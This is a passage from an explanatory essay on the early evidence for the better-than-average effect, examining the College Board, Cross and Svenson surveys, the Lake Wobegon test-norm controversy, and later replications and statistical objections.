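# The first evidence for the better-than-average effect: the College Board, Cross and Svenson surveys

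## What the effect is and how it got its names

The better-than-average effect is the finding that most people rate themselves above the average of their group. For example, the psychologist David Myers reports in *How Do I Love Me?* that nearly two-thirds of Americans agree with the statement "I am more intelligent than the average person". The effect is one of the most robust findings in social psychology. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled 124 articles with more than 950,000 participants and found that people rated themselves, on average, 0.78 standard deviations above their typical peer, which is large for the field.

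Writers on the effect usually cite three surveys as its first evidence. The College Board, which runs the SAT college entrance test, surveyed US high school seniors in 1976-77. K. Patricia Cross published a survey of university teachers in Nebraska in 1977, and Ola Svenson published one of American and Swedish drivers in 1981. In all three, most respondents placed themselves above average or in the better half.

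Psychologists had a practical reason to ask people how they compare with the rest of a group. There is no agreed test of honesty or charm, so a researcher cannot check a self-rating against the true value, but can check a group's ratings against one another. If the typical member of a group claims to be better than the typical member, some of the ratings are probably wrong, even if nobody can say which. Zell and colleagues distinguish the better-than-average effect from two related findings. Unrealistic optimism concerns what people expect to happen to them. Studies of the Dunning-Kruger effect compare people's estimates of how they did on a particular test with their actual scores.

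### Mean, median and percentile rank

Most people can be above average if the average is the mean, but not if it is the median. Suppose ten people take a test. One scores 5 and the others score 71, 72, 73 and so on up to 79. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by the number of people, which is 680 divided by 10, or 68. Nine of the ten people beat it. The median splits the group in half. It is 74.5, midway between the fifth-lowest score, 74, and the sixth, 75, and only five people beat it.

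The one terrible score lowers the mean but does not affect the median. If the weakest person had scored 70, the mean and median would both be 74.5, and five people would score above both. In a group of any size, everyone except one person can be above the mean, but no more than half can be above the median.

A percentile rank is the percentage of a group that a person stands above. In a group of ten people with different scores, someone who stands above seven others has a rank of 70. The ten ranks run from 0 to 90 and average 45. In larger groups the average gets closer to 50, but it can never exceed it, whatever the scores are. So if a group's members claim ranks that average 65, some of those claims must be false.

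Psychologists have not always distinguished the mean from the median. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) cited Cross's survey, in which 94% of the teachers said they did above-average work, and wrote that this "cannot possibly be true". It could be true if "average" meant the mean and the other 6% were bad enough at their work. Zell and colleagues write that only half of a population can be above average unless the distribution is negatively skewed, meaning that it has a long tail of low values like the 5 in the example. They think such distributions are rare. They also regard percentile questions as the least ambiguous evidence of bias, because those questions refer to the median.

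### What a comparative self-rating needs

A researcher who wants people to rate themselves against others has to choose a trait, a comparison group and a response scale. In a 1995 experiment by Mark Alicke and four colleagues, which Zell and colleagues use as their model case, college students compared themselves with the average student of their own sex. They rated themselves on 20 good traits, such as "dependable", and 20 bad ones, such as "meddlesome", using a seven-point scale from "much less" to "much more", with "about the same" in the middle.

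Other researchers have changed the scale. Some ask people to rate themselves and the average person separately, then subtract one rating from the other. Alicke did this with 154 traits in 1985. Some offer only "above average" and "below average", so a person who feels average has to choose one. Others ask for a percentile rank. Zell and colleagues found a larger effect when people compared themselves with the average person in a single answer than when they gave two separate ratings.

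The comparison group matters at least as much. Every member of a chess club can truthfully claim to play better than the median adult. The rule that no more than half can be above the median holds only if the respondents are the comparison group or a fair sample of it.

### Three names for one finding

The oldest name is French and predates all three surveys. Codol (1975), in *On the so‐called ‘superior conformity of the self’ behavior*, brought together twenty experiments on how people compare themselves with others in their group. People tended to present themselves as following the group's norms more closely than the others did. Codol called this "superior conformity of the self", or the "PIP effect". PIP stands for *primus inter pares*, Latin for "first among equals", as Seca (2019) explains in *Comparaison et incomparabilité sociales*. A French study of ageing, *Processus de comparaison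 sociale, conformité supérieure de soi et vieillissement*, traces Codol's work on the effect back to 1973.

Codol attributed the behaviour to a conflict between wanting to fit in and wanting to stand out. A person who fits in better than everyone else partly satisfies both wishes. His idea is narrower than the better-than-average effect because it concerns conformity to what a particular group values. Later writers who list "primus inter pares effect" as a synonym use the term more broadly than he did.

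In English, the phrase "better than average" was in use before it became the name of the effect. Myers used it in the title of an article, "Can we all be better than average?", which dates from 1982 or earlier, judging by its place among the publications he lists in *Self-Serving Bias*. The same question is a heading in his 1982 magazine essay on pride, *The Inflated Self*, now on the site Religion Online. There he proposed as a rule that most people will usually rate themselves above average on qualities that are subjective and socially valued. Myers considered this one part of the self-serving bias, the tendency to see oneself, and one's part in events, favourably.

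The word "effect" seems to have come later. Two much-cited papers, Alicke's (1985) and Jonathon Brown's (1986), have titles about "self-evaluation" and "self-enhancement biases". Alicke and his colleagues used "the better-than-average effect" in a title in 1995, though psychologists may well have been using the name for years before that, in conversation or in the body of papers. *Do you think you’re better than average?* (2012), an 80,000 Hours article for general readers, uses the name interchangeably with "illusory superiority" and "the Lake Wobegon effect".

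The term "illusory superiority" is usually credited to Nico Van Yperen and Bram Buunk, whose 1991 chapter was in Dutch and has *illusoire superioriteit* in its title. The English phrase appears a year later in the abstract of another Dutch paper (Hoorens and Buunk, 1992, *Zelfdienende Vertekeningen in Sociale Vergelijking*), which defines it as "the belief to be better than others". In that study, high school students rated themselves and a comparison person, and they showed a stronger effect when they rated the other person first.

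The word "illusory" implies that the belief is false, which that definition does not require. Anyone who uses the name for a survey result assumes that the respondents were wrong, and a survey without an outside measure of the trait may not be able to show this. The name "better-than-average effect" does not imply that they were wrong.

### Lake Wobegon

The effect's best-known nickname comes from Lake Wobegon, a fictional town in Minnesota. According to Wiktionary's *Lake Wobegon*, Garrison Keillor made up the town in 1976 and told stories about it on the American radio programme *A Prairie Home Companion*. Science News' *Lake Wobegon Averages* gives the show's stock description of the town, which has strong women, handsome men and children who are all "above average".

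People first named an "effect" after this joke when discussing school tests. John Jacob Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, had noticed that his state's pupils scored well above the national norm even though the state was near the bottom on income and college entrance scores. He paid for a survey of all 50 states through a small campaign group, Friends for Education. In *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools*, Cannell (1987) reported that no state fell below the publishers' norm for elementary schools on any of the six main commercial tests. Of the 3,503 school districts for which he had results, 82% were above the norm. His more famous figure of 90% is an estimate that allows for richer states that had not supplied full results. Some big cities, including Detroit and Chicago, scored below the norm, according to *Normed Tests Skewed To Find Most Pupils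 'Above Average'* (Rothman, 1987).

All 50 states could score above the national norm because the publishers tested a sample of pupils once, called the result the norm, and compared later pupils with it for years. This could not happen if the norm were the mean score of the same pupils in the same year, because that mean is a weighted average of the 50 state means, which cannot all exceed it. Test companies told Rothman that they set new norms every five to seven years; Cannell put it at eight to ten. With a comparison group in the past, every child in the country can be above average. Among the states that gave all their third graders the Comprehensive Test of Basic Skills, one of the six tests, West Virginia had the lowest mathematics scores, but its pupils were still at the 54th percentile of a group from 1981.

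Publishers and Cannell disagreed about why scores had risen above the old norms. Publishers said that pupils had improved since the norms were set, and Education Week (1988) also reported this position. Cannell thought that the norms had been too low from the start and that schools were teaching to the test. His best evidence on the norms came from a test that its publisher normed in 1984-85 and began selling the following year. Arkansas and Oklahoma, two states with weak results elsewhere, scored around the 60th percentile in the test's first year of use, when pupils had had little time to improve since the norming.

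On teaching to the test, Cannell pointed out that many schools reused the same questions year after year. Three states tried to prevent this by rotating questions or testing different schools each year, and all three reported no gains. He also cited Washington, D.C., where scores fell by 20 percentile points when the city replaced a seventeen-year-old test with a five-year-old one. But the city changed its questions and norms at the same time, so either could account for the drop.

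Cannell repeated the exercise two years later and found 48 of the 50 states above average, according to Education Week (1989). By then he was accusing educators outright of cheating. A later analysis, *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, also blames lax test security and argues that scores were inflated even on tests with no serious consequences for schools.

Cannell's puzzle came from outdated test norms, not from people's opinions of themselves. A pupil at the 54th percentile had scored higher than 54% of the 1981 group, but parents were misled because "average" referred to that earlier group and not to current pupils. In a comparative self-rating, respondents also supply the scores, and they normally compare themselves with people of their own time. Updating the norms would have resolved Cannell's puzzle, but it would not stop most people in a group from rating themselves in the top half.

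The nickname seems to date from the argument over Cannell's first report. That report's title does not contain it, although Cannell (2006), in *"Lake Woebegone," Twenty Years Later*, later applied it to both of his reports. The earliest use listed in *Lake Wobegon effect*, an entry in the online dictionary of new words Word Spy, is a 1988 news story about Chester Finn, an assistant secretary at the US Education Department. After a closed meeting with test-makers, Finn said most of them agreed that their tests showed a "Lake Wobegon effect". A measurement journal devoted its summer issue that year to the subject. *The "Lake Wobegon effect"* (1991), an article in the *Journal of School Psychology*, still used the phrase only for Cannell's finding.

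The name moved to self-ratings some time in the following years. In 1994 the economists Nan Maxwell and Jane Lopus published "The Lake Wobegon Effect in Student Self-Reported Data", about students who overstate their own achievements. That is close to the psychologists' sense, though overstating a grade misreports a record and involves no comparison with other people. The psychologist Justin Kruger made the comparison explicit in the abstract of *Lake Wobegon be gone!* (1999), where he likened most people to the inhabitants of Keillor's town because most people believe their abilities are above average. He cited Keillor's 1985 novel for the town. The pun in his title works only for readers who already know the name, so psychologists had probably been using it for a while.

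## The College Board and Cross surveys, 1976-77

The College Board was collecting information about college applicants, and Cross was looking for ways to improve teaching at one university. Neither survey was a study of how people see themselves, but both included self-ratings among many other questions, and psychologists later picked out those answers.

### The Student Descriptive Questionnaire

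The students' self-ratings come from the Student Descriptive Questionnaire, an optional form that the College Board introduced in 1971 as part of its testing program. Freeberg (1988) explains in *Analysis of the Revised Student Descriptive Questionnaire, Phase I* that applicants used the form to describe their interests, activities, plans and abilities. The Board forwarded the answers to the colleges each applicant named. It wanted to give admissions officers, guidance counselors and program planners more information for their decisions.

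The form had 63 questions until 1985-86, when the Board cut it to 42 and focused it more on academic matters. Most of the questions did not involve comparing oneself with others. The College Board's *Middle States. College-Bound Seniors, 1978* (1978), a summary for one region, covers self-reported grades and class rank, parents' income, ethnic background, intended subjects of study, housing preferences and extracurricular activities. The self-ratings that later became famous concerned leadership, athletics and getting along with others.

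Applicants who claimed to be outstanding leaders were making the claim to college admissions offices, which gave them a good reason to exaggerate. Colleges did value leadership. *Study Cites Non-Academic Factors as Predictors of College Success* (Olson, 1985) describes a study of 3,767 students at nine colleges, where committees picked out the most successful students and gave almost equal weight to scholarship, leadership and individual achievement. The College Board's president, George Hanford, told reporters that the questionnaire reflected some non-academic qualities but that the Board did not turn these answers into scores for colleges. Exaggerating may have gained applicants very little, though few of them would have known that.

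Students seem to have been fairly honest about facts that could be checked. In the 1970s, researchers compared answers on the form with school transcripts and found that most students had reported their class rank accurately. Freeberg's later study of the revised form also examined facts that other records could confirm, and whether a student's answers were consistent with one another. Schools keep no record of how well a pupil gets along with others, so this kind of check provides little evidence about the accuracy of the self-ratings.

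### Three versions of the same figures

Myers writes that his interest in self-serving bias began when he noticed a result "buried" in a College Board survey of 829,000 high school seniors. On "ability to get along with others", 0% rated themselves below average. He puts the share above average at 85%, made up of 60% who placed themselves in the top 10% and another 25% in the top 1%.

The figures usually reported are that 70% of students rated themselves above average in leadership and 60% in athletic ability. The most extreme result was for getting along with others, the vaguest of the three abilities. A student who has never made a school team has some idea of where he stands as an athlete, but a student who gets along with others worse than most people do has a much harder time finding that out.

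Many accounts give the number of students as a million instead of 829,000. *Superiority bias*, an article in the children's online encyclopedia KidzSearch, mentions "approximately one million students per year", but that is the number who took the SAT. Both numbers are probably right. The College Board's *College Bound Seniors, 1974-75* (1975) covers about a million students in the testing programme, two years before the survey. The questionnaire was optional, and 829,000 answers from a million students would be a plausible response rate of 83%, since the Board's report on 1980-81 had background information on 90% of students, according to Education Week.

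No students rated themselves below average at getting along with others, but some popular accounts also misread this 0% as meaning that every student claimed to be above average. If 85% rated themselves above average, the other 15% must have ticked "average" or skipped the question.

It is less clear whether the 25% in the top 1% are part of the 60% in the top 10%. Myers treats them as separate groups, because he adds them together to get 85%. In ordinary usage, though, everyone in the top 1% is also in the top 10%. If the 85% is a separate count, the two readings give very different pictures of how the students answered:

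| Self-rating for getting along with others | If the 25% are separate from the 60% | If the 25% are part of the 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Rest of the top 10% | 60% | 35% |
| Above average, but below the top 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Average, or no answer | 15% | 15% |
| Below average | 0% | 0% |

The right-hand column looks more natural. On Myers's reading, many students called themselves average and many put themselves in the top tenth, but nobody chose anything in between. That could happen only if the form had no plain "above average" answer. But if the 85% is Myers's own sum and the groups overlap, the share above average could be anything from 60% upwards. The question remains unsettled without the Board's original table. The two readings differ on how many students claimed to be in the top tenth (60% or 85%), but on either one a quarter claimed to be in the top hundredth.

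### Could the applicants have been right?

Accounts of the survey also disagree about the comparison group. According to KidzSearch, the students rated themselves against "the median of the sample", meaning the other students who filled in the form. No more than half could have been above that median, so the 70% who rated themselves above it for leadership could not all have been right. Other accounts have the students comparing themselves with people of their own age. This is more likely, because a 17-year-old has some idea of what other 17-year-olds are like but wouldn't know who else was filling in the form.

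If the students were comparing themselves with people their own age, they were not a fair sample of that group. Myers calls them "high school seniors", but they had all registered for a college entrance test. The Educational Policy Institute (2024) points out that students choose whether to take the SAT, so test-takers do not represent all high school seniors. Poorer students and those from minorities are less likely to register. The same was presumably true in 1976. Students who run clubs and captain teams are plausibly more likely than others to apply to college, so more than half of the applicants may have been above-average leaders for their age. It is less obvious why applicants would be easier to get along with.

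In principle, this could explain the whole result. The United States had roughly four million people of each year of age at the time, so the 829,000 students were about a fifth of their age group. If everyone means the same thing by getting along with others, and the students who filled in the form were the best in the country at it, then all of them would belong to the better half of the age group, which contains two million people. So 85% of them, or even 100%, could have been above average.

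The most agreeable tenth of young people in America contains only 400,000 people, but 60% of the students, or about 497,000, claimed to be in it. Nearly 100,000 of them must have been wrong, even on the implausible assumption that all 400,000 filled in the form. About 207,000 students claimed to be in the top hundredth, which contains 40,000 people, so at least four out of five of them were wrong.

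The survey is better evidence of error at the very top of the scale than around the middle. Most writers repeat the shares who rated themselves above average in leadership and athletics, but those ratings could be accurate for a group of college applicants. The quarter who put themselves in the top 1% could not all have been right, whichever plausible group they were comparing themselves with.

### Cross's survey of teachers

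In 1976 the University of Nebraska commissioned K. Patricia Cross, a researcher on higher education, to study how it could improve its teaching. Kanuka, Smith and colleagues report in *Forty years on* that she interviewed 42 teachers she had selected, used the interviews to write a questionnaire, and mailed it that spring to more than 1,000 faculty members. She reported the results to the university the same year, and in 1977 she published the article that psychologists cite.

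About three-quarters of the respondents were men, and 61% were 44 or younger. Assistant, associate and full professors were all well represented. Most of the questions that Kanuka and colleagues reuse are about what would improve teaching. For example, 81% of the Nebraska teachers thought it very or extremely important for the university to reward good teaching as it rewarded good research, but only 30% considered workshops run by experts that important.

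For one question, the teachers rated their own teaching. About forty years later, Kanuka and colleagues asked teachers at two Canadian universities the same question. The table shows all three sets of answers.

| Rating of own teaching | Nebraska | Alberta | Mount Royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding (top 10%) | 21% | 28% | 24% |
| Very good (top 25%) | 47% | 51% | 52% |
| Good (upper half) | 26% | 18% | 20% |
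| Below average | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Cannot say | 5% | 3% | 3% |

The well-known 94% is the sum of the first three Nebraska figures, 21, 47 and 26. The first two add up to the 68% who placed themselves in the top quarter. These groups clearly don't overlap, because each teacher gave one answer and the column adds up to 100. Most of the remaining 6% said they could not rate themselves, and only 1% of all the teachers chose "below average". Of the 95% who chose a rank, about 99% put themselves in the upper half.

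Cross summed this up by writing that more than 90% "rate themselves as above-average teachers", and she thought it a bad sign for the improvement of teaching. Dunning and colleagues later wrote of "college professors" who said they did "above-average work", without mentioning that the professors all came from one university. Both descriptions use "above-average", but the lowest of the three favourable answers was "upper half", which refers to the median and not the mean, so a few very bad teachers pulling down the mean could not make the 94% right.

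The ranks also show how large the error would be. A teacher in the top 10% has a percentile rank of at least 90, one in the top 25% at least 75, and one in the upper half at least 50. If every teacher has the lowest rank that fits their answer, with zero for those who said "below average", the average for those who ranked themselves is (21 × 90 + 47 × 75 + 26 × 50) ÷ 95, or about 71. The true average of a group's ranks within itself cannot be more than 50.

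This calculation works only if the teachers were comparing themselves with a group that they fairly represented, and the answer options did not specify one. A teacher might have thought of colleagues at Nebraska, university teachers in general or the teachers he had once had. Cross may also have heard mostly from good teachers, since people who dislike teaching might throw away a questionnaire about it. Kanuka and colleagues give no response rate for Nebraska, but if 68% of those who replied really were in the top quarter of the faculty, the rate must have been below 37%, because those teachers could not have made up more than 25% of everyone who received the questionnaire. Teachers in the top quarter would also have to have been about six times as likely to reply as the rest.

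### A scale with little room at the bottom

Three of the four ranks on Cross's scale were above the middle, so a teacher answering at random would have landed in the upper half three times out of four. The answers were far from random, but the choice of ranks probably still pushed them upwards. Because the scale had no "average" rank, a teacher who felt close to the middle had to choose between "good" and "below average", and few would have chosen "below average".

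The scale also paired each rank with a word, so "upper half" appeared alongside "good". All the teachers at a university could be good at their job, but only half of them can be in the upper half. A teacher who ticked that line because it began with "good" may not have meant to make a comparison. Cross's figures cannot separate such teachers from those who did compare themselves with their colleagues.

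By contrast, the Higher Education Research Institute (HERI) at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses a balanced scale in its survey of new college students. It asks them to compare themselves with "the average person your age" and offers five answers: highest 10%, above average, average, below average and lowest 10%. In 2004, 70% of entering students rated their academic ability as above average or in the highest 10%. So people still rate themselves highly when they have as many answers below the middle as above it. But most of the 70% may well have been right, because they were comparing themselves with everyone their age, including those who had not gone to college.

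### The Canadian repeat

Kanuka and colleagues wanted to know whether a new generation of teachers would answer differently. They chose two different kinds of university: Alberta, a large one focused on research, and Mount Royal, a medium-sized former college focused on teaching. At Alberta they emailed a random half of the faculty (819 people) and got 520 usable answers (63.5%). At Mount Royal they emailed all 371 faculty members and got 180 (48.5%). A conference abstract by Smith, Kanuka and Luth gives slightly smaller samples of 514 and 178.

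The Canadian teachers rated themselves even higher than the Nebraska teachers. At Alberta and Mount Royal, 79% and 76% put themselves in the top quarter, compared with 68% in Cross's survey. The two Canadian universities did not differ significantly from each other. This is a little surprising, since teachers at a university devoted to teaching might have had better grounds for a high rating. It would make sense if people at both places were comparing themselves with their own colleagues, or if they were mostly responding to the adjectives.

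The Canadian teachers were also older than those Cross surveyed. At Alberta 24% were 44 or younger, and at Mount Royal 28%, compared with 61% at Nebraska. Experience might have made the Canadians better teachers than the Nebraska group, but it could not increase the share who were in the top quarter of their own faculty.

Nebraska's high self-ratings may partly reflect better teachers being more likely to reply, but the repeat's response rates are known, so the effect of nonresponse can be checked there. At Alberta, 63.5% of the invited teachers replied, and 79% of those placed themselves in the top quarter, which is about half of everyone invited. At Mount Royal the figure is about 37% of everyone invited. If the teachers were comparing themselves with their own colleagues, a good many were wrong at both universities, even if everyone who ignored the email was a worse teacher than everyone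 who answered it. However, the repeat used Cross's scale, so it doesn't show how many would have called themselves average if they had been able to.

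## Svenson's 1981 study of drivers

In *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?* (1981), the Swedish psychologist Ola Svenson asked students to rank their driving against that of the other people in the room. His design avoided two faults in Cross's survey. Her figures don't show whom the teachers were comparing themselves with, and her scale had only one rank below the middle.

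### Earlier surveys of drivers

Svenson wanted firmer evidence that most drivers consider themselves safer than average. In several older surveys, 70 to 80% of drivers had put themselves in the safer half of "drivers in general", but the published accounts gave few details of how the surveys were conducted. "Drivers in general" is also vague, since one person might think of everyone with a licence and another of a driver who had recently cut in front of him. And if careful drivers are more willing to answer questions about road safety, many of the 70 to 80% may have been right.

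Svenson also drew on *Psychology of drivers in traffic accidents*, in which Preston and Harris (1965) compared 50 drivers hospitalized after crashes with drivers who had no accident history. They matched each injured driver with one of the same sex, race and education and about the same age. The two groups rated their own driving almost identically, much closer to "expert" than to "very poor". The injured drivers had committed more traffic violations, and their accounts of who was to blame for the crash often differed from the police reports.

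The traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans takes this to mean that most of the 100 drivers thought themselves more skilful than most other people. But the drivers rated themselves on a scale from "very poor" to "expert", not against other people, and if most drivers are competent, most can truthfully answer near the "expert" end. The study suggests that a serious crash does little to lower drivers' opinions of themselves, although the injured drivers had not been asked to rate themselves before they crashed. In *How you can reduce your risk* (2004), Evans also cites a study in which, by contrast, drivers who had been in crashes rated their ability lower.

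### Ranking oneself within a room

Svenson questioned 81 students in Oregon, whose median age was 22, and 80 in Stockholm, whose median age was 33. He asked 41 of the Americans and 45 of the Swedes about their driving skill, and the other 40 Americans and 35 Swedes about how safely they drove. Each student answered only one of the questions, so they couldn't adjust one answer to fit the other.

Svenson told the students that the room must contain a safest and a least safe driver. Each student then marked their own position on a scale of ten percentile bands, from 0–10% for the least safe drivers to 91–100% for the safest. The skill question worked the same way.

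Because the students compared themselves with one another, it did not matter whether unusually good drivers had taken part. The scale had five bands in each half, so students answering at random would have split about evenly between the two halves.

The scale still had no middle answer. A student who felt exactly average had to choose between 41–50% and 51–60%. The students also knew very little about how the others drove. Svenson acknowledged that this made the question difficult and asked for their best estimate.

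Later accounts often get the comparison group wrong. Zell and colleagues write that the students compared themselves with others at their university, who might really have been worse drivers than the people who volunteered. Svenson's abstract may have added to the confusion by referring to "the average driver in each group", although participants used the scale to rank themselves.

### The answers

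The table shows the results and the shares expected if every student had known their true rank. The figures for the safest 30% and 20% come from Evans.

| Where students placed themselves | If all were right | Oregon | Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the safer half | 50% | 88% | 77% |
| Among the safest 30% | 30% | 83% | 51% |
| Among the safest 20% | 20% | 60% | 23% |
| In the more skilful half | 50% | 93% | 69% |

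These percentages come from small samples. On safety, 35 of the 40 Americans and 27 of the 35 Swedes put themselves above the median. On skill, 38 of the 41 Americans and 31 of the 45 Swedes did.

In a group of 40, no more than 20 people can be above the median, so at least 15 of the 35 Americans who claimed to be in the safer half were wrong. The same calculation gives at least 10 mistaken Swedes on safety, and at least 18 Americans and 9 Swedes on skill. Altogether, at least 52 of the 161 students were wrong about which half of their group they were in. This assumes that everyone in a group meant the same thing by safe or skilful driving.

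Evans compared the students' claims with the true shares at 36 points along the scale, nine for each of the four groups, and found the claims too high at 33 of them. The three exceptions all came from the Swedes, fewer of whom claimed the very highest ranks than could truthfully have done so.

Svenson also reported each group's median answer. For safety, it fell in the 81–90% band in Oregon and the 71–80% band in Stockholm. For skill, the paper's text gives 61–70% for the Americans and 51–60% for the Swedes, but the responses in its table put each median one band higher, at 71–80% and 61–70%. The table is the better guide because the median can be counted directly from it. On those figures, at least half of the Americans placed themselves among the most skilful 30% of their group.

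### Oregon and Stockholm

Svenson ran no significance tests, although Zell and colleagues describe the ratings as "significantly" above the 50th percentile. The counts alone prove that some students were wrong about their rank in the room, but a test matters for generalising from these students to Americans and Swedes.

The share claiming to be in the safer half differs between the two countries by only ten percentage points, or about four people in a group of forty, and chance could easily produce a gap that small. The gap in claims about skill is 24 points. Chance would produce one that large only about one time in a hundred, so the two groups probably did answer differently.

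Evans attributes the difference to "presumably more modest" Swedes, but Svenson also recruited the two groups in different ways and questioned them in different settings, and the Swedes were typically eleven years older. The effect of age is unclear. Zell and colleagues found that the better-than-average effect is somewhat weaker in older samples, which fits the Swedish answers, but their estimates imply only a small difference between ages 22 and 33. In a later repeat of Svenson's study, older drivers rated themselves higher than younger ones, which would make the Swedes' lower ratings more surprising.

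People in different countries may also use the same scale differently. Sivak and Soler, in *Driver self-assessment in Spain and the U.S.A*, found that Spanish drivers chose the middle answer more often than American drivers, though most drivers in both countries viewed themselves positively. A habit of avoiding extreme answers would make the Swedes look modest in Svenson's table even if they thought as well of their driving as the Americans did. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (2025) still distinguishes between the two groups, arguing that rational people with limited information could have given the Swedish answers but not the American ones.

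### Can most drivers be safer than the average driver?

The Norwegian traffic researcher Rune Elvik objected to the ridicule that such surveys attract. In *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* (2013), he showed that most drivers are safer than the mean driver, with the share ranging from about 70% to 90% in the data sets he examined. A companion paper in Norwegian, *Er det mulig at flertallet av førere er sikrere enn gjennomsnittsføreren?*, covers eleven data sets and gives a range of 60% to 90%.

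His oldest example is a set of 29,531 drivers in Connecticut. Between 1931 and 1933, 26,259 of them (89%) had no accidents, 2,874 had one, and 398 had two to four. The mean was 0.126 accidents per driver, so every driver with no accidents was below the mean.

Three years without an accident can be luck, so Elvik estimated how many accidents each driver should expect in the long run. His formula moves a driver's own record towards the mean of the group:

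expected accidents = x + (mean ÷ variance) × (mean − x)

Here x is the number of accidents the driver had, and the variance measures how much that number differs between drivers. In Connecticut the variance was 0.145. For a driver with no accidents, the formula gives (0.126 ÷ 0.145) × 0.126, or about 0.11. Over the next three years, these drivers averaged 0.101 accidents. Those who had had one accident averaged 0.199, about twice as many, so a past accident is some evidence of a higher risk.

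The drivers with clean records therefore had an expected rate about 13% below the mean. In most of Elvik's data sets, the majority of drivers were 10 to 20% safer than the mean. The majority was smaller among Belfast trolleybus drivers, who averaged more than two accidents each, because fewer people have a clean record when accidents are that common.

Elvik's upper figures are probably too high. His method gives every accident-free driver the same expected rate, although some of them are dangerous drivers who were lucky. If drivers' true accident rates follow the gamma distribution, a skewed curve that statisticians often use for this purpose, the Connecticut figures imply that a clear majority of drivers, a little under two-thirds, were still safer than the mean.

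This objection does not apply to the rankings of Svenson's students, because their ranks refer to the median and not the mean. Elvik writes that Svenson asked for a comparison with an average driver, but also notes that Svenson treated the median driver as average. The objection does apply to a 1985 remark by Svenson and two colleagues that most people cannot be safer than average, just as most cannot have above-average intelligence. The remark is false if "average" refers to the mean accident rate, because most drivers can have a rate below the mean.

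The same point applies to surveys that ask about "an average driver". In *Comparative perceptions of driver ability*, McCormick and colleagues (1986) had 178 drivers rate "me as a driver", "an average driver" and "a very good driver" on eight scales, such as dangerous to safe and tense to relaxed. Up to 80% rated themselves above the average driver. If they had the mean accident rate in mind, a large majority could have been right that they were safer. But accident records don't show whether most drivers are more relaxed or considerate than the mean. The drivers did rate themselves below "a very good driver", so many were claiming to be fairly good but not outstanding.

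"Safe" can also mean different things, so two groups of drivers could each fairly call themselves the safer one. Elvik counts accidents per driver per year, which favours people who seldom drive. In one study he quotes, drivers who covered about 1,300 kilometres a year had fewer accidents per year than those who covered 25,500, but about twelve times as many per kilometre.

Elvik complains that none of the researchers who asked drivers how safe they were had checked the answers against the same drivers' accident records. Preston and Harris came close by choosing drivers based on their accident history, but they did not ask them to compare themselves with other people. Groeger and Grande, in *Self-preserving assessments of skill?*, had an instructor watch and assess more than 100 drivers who had rated their own ability against a novice's. The self-ratings did not relate to actual ability.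 One instructor's judgement is an imperfect measure too, but this result gives little support to the idea that people who think they drive well are right.

### The 2023 replication

No one closely replicated Svenson's study for decades, although researchers often asked similar questions. In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 1,203 American drivers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In 2019, they asked all the drivers about both safety and skill.

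The online participants were not in a room together, as Svenson's were, so they compared themselves with drivers in their own state. This loses the best feature of Svenson's design, which was that the answers contradicted one another. A few hundred people from all over the country could, in principle, all be better than the median driver in their states, although there is no obvious reason why Mechanical Turk workers would be such good drivers.

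Koppel and colleagues also tested whether the lack of a middle answer had affected Svenson's results. For each question, they randomly assigned participants to one of three scales: their best reconstruction of Svenson's ten bands, a version with an extra option for exactly 50%, or a seven-point scale from "far below average" to "far above average".

| Scale | Safety: above the middle | Safety: at the middle | Skill: above the middle | Skill: at the middle |
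|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten bands | 93% | not offered | 91% | not offered |
| Ten bands plus 50% | 91% | 6% | 78% | 15% |
| Seven points | 81% | 16% | 75% | 21% |

Offering a middle answer of 50% made little difference to the safety ratings, but it cut the share who claimed above-median skill from 91% to 78%. The share who rated their skill below the middle fell only from 9% to 7%. Some of Svenson's "above-median" students therefore probably felt average and chose the higher of the two central bands. This can explain only a small part of his result, since most of his American students put themselves in the top 30%.

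The median answer for both safety and skill was in the 71–80% band, with or without the 50% option. The American median for skill calculated from Svenson's table is in the same band. Koppel and colleagues compare the new medians with those in Svenson's text instead, which makes it look as if Americans had come to rate their skill more highly since 1981.

The wording blurs the distinction between safety and skill a little, because Svenson began the safety question with how safely people drive but then told participants to compare their "own skill" with other people's. Participants who rated themselves highly on one also tended to rate themselves highly on the other, though the two ratings were far from identical.

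### How typical is driving?

Driving became the standard example of the better-than-average effect, but Svenson asked drivers for a percentile rank, which tends to produce a weaker effect than most other types of question. In the meta-analysis by Zell and colleagues, people who gave a percentile rank put themselves an average of 0.62 standard deviations above the middle. The figure was 0.91 when people compared themselves with the average person on a rating scale, and 1.00 when they had to choose between "above average" and "below average". The effect was also smaller for abilities (0.51) than for personality traits (0.89), and it reversed for abilities that people find hard, with most people rating themselves below average.

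Zell and colleagues found little sign overall that journals had favoured studies with large effects. But when they assumed the most severe bias, the effect fell to 0.21 for percentile questions and 0.09 for abilities. Svenson's result is much larger than the typical result for either.

A much larger survey of drivers has since produced more moderate figures. In *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, Zhang and Steinbach (2026) report on a survey of 2,699 licensed American drivers by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, in July and August 2025. They weighted the answers to match the national population. When asked to compare themselves with "other drivers", 78% said they were safer and 61% more skilful. Only about 1% called themselves less safe, and 4% less skilful. Svenson's American students had claimed above-median skill slightly more often than above-median safety, but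 each group had only about forty students, so the difference may have been due to chance.

Elvik's objection applies here too, because the survey asked about "other drivers" without mentioning ranks. Many of the 78% could be safer than the mean driver. The objection is weaker for the 31% who called themselves "much safer", since most drivers are only slightly safer than the mean.

The drivers flattered themselves less about speed. Half said they drove about as fast as others, and 19% said they drove faster. A driver can read his speed off a dial and see whether he is overtaking people, but he has no such measure of his skill. Many people also see nothing wrong with driving fast, and 48% admitted to driving 15 miles per hour over the limit on a freeway in the past month. Drivers who considered themselves more skilful than others were more likely to report doing this repeatedly, and to report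 running red lights and tailgating. Zhang and Steinbach connect this with overconfidence, but the survey did not measure anyone's skill, and some of these drivers may have been both skilful and reckless.

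## How the findings were first explained, and whether they show error

Cross and Svenson each briefly explained their figures, and psychologists soon offered other explanations. Nearly all of these researchers assumed that the respondents had misjudged themselves. Two economists later argued that people who reason without bias could have given many of the same answers.

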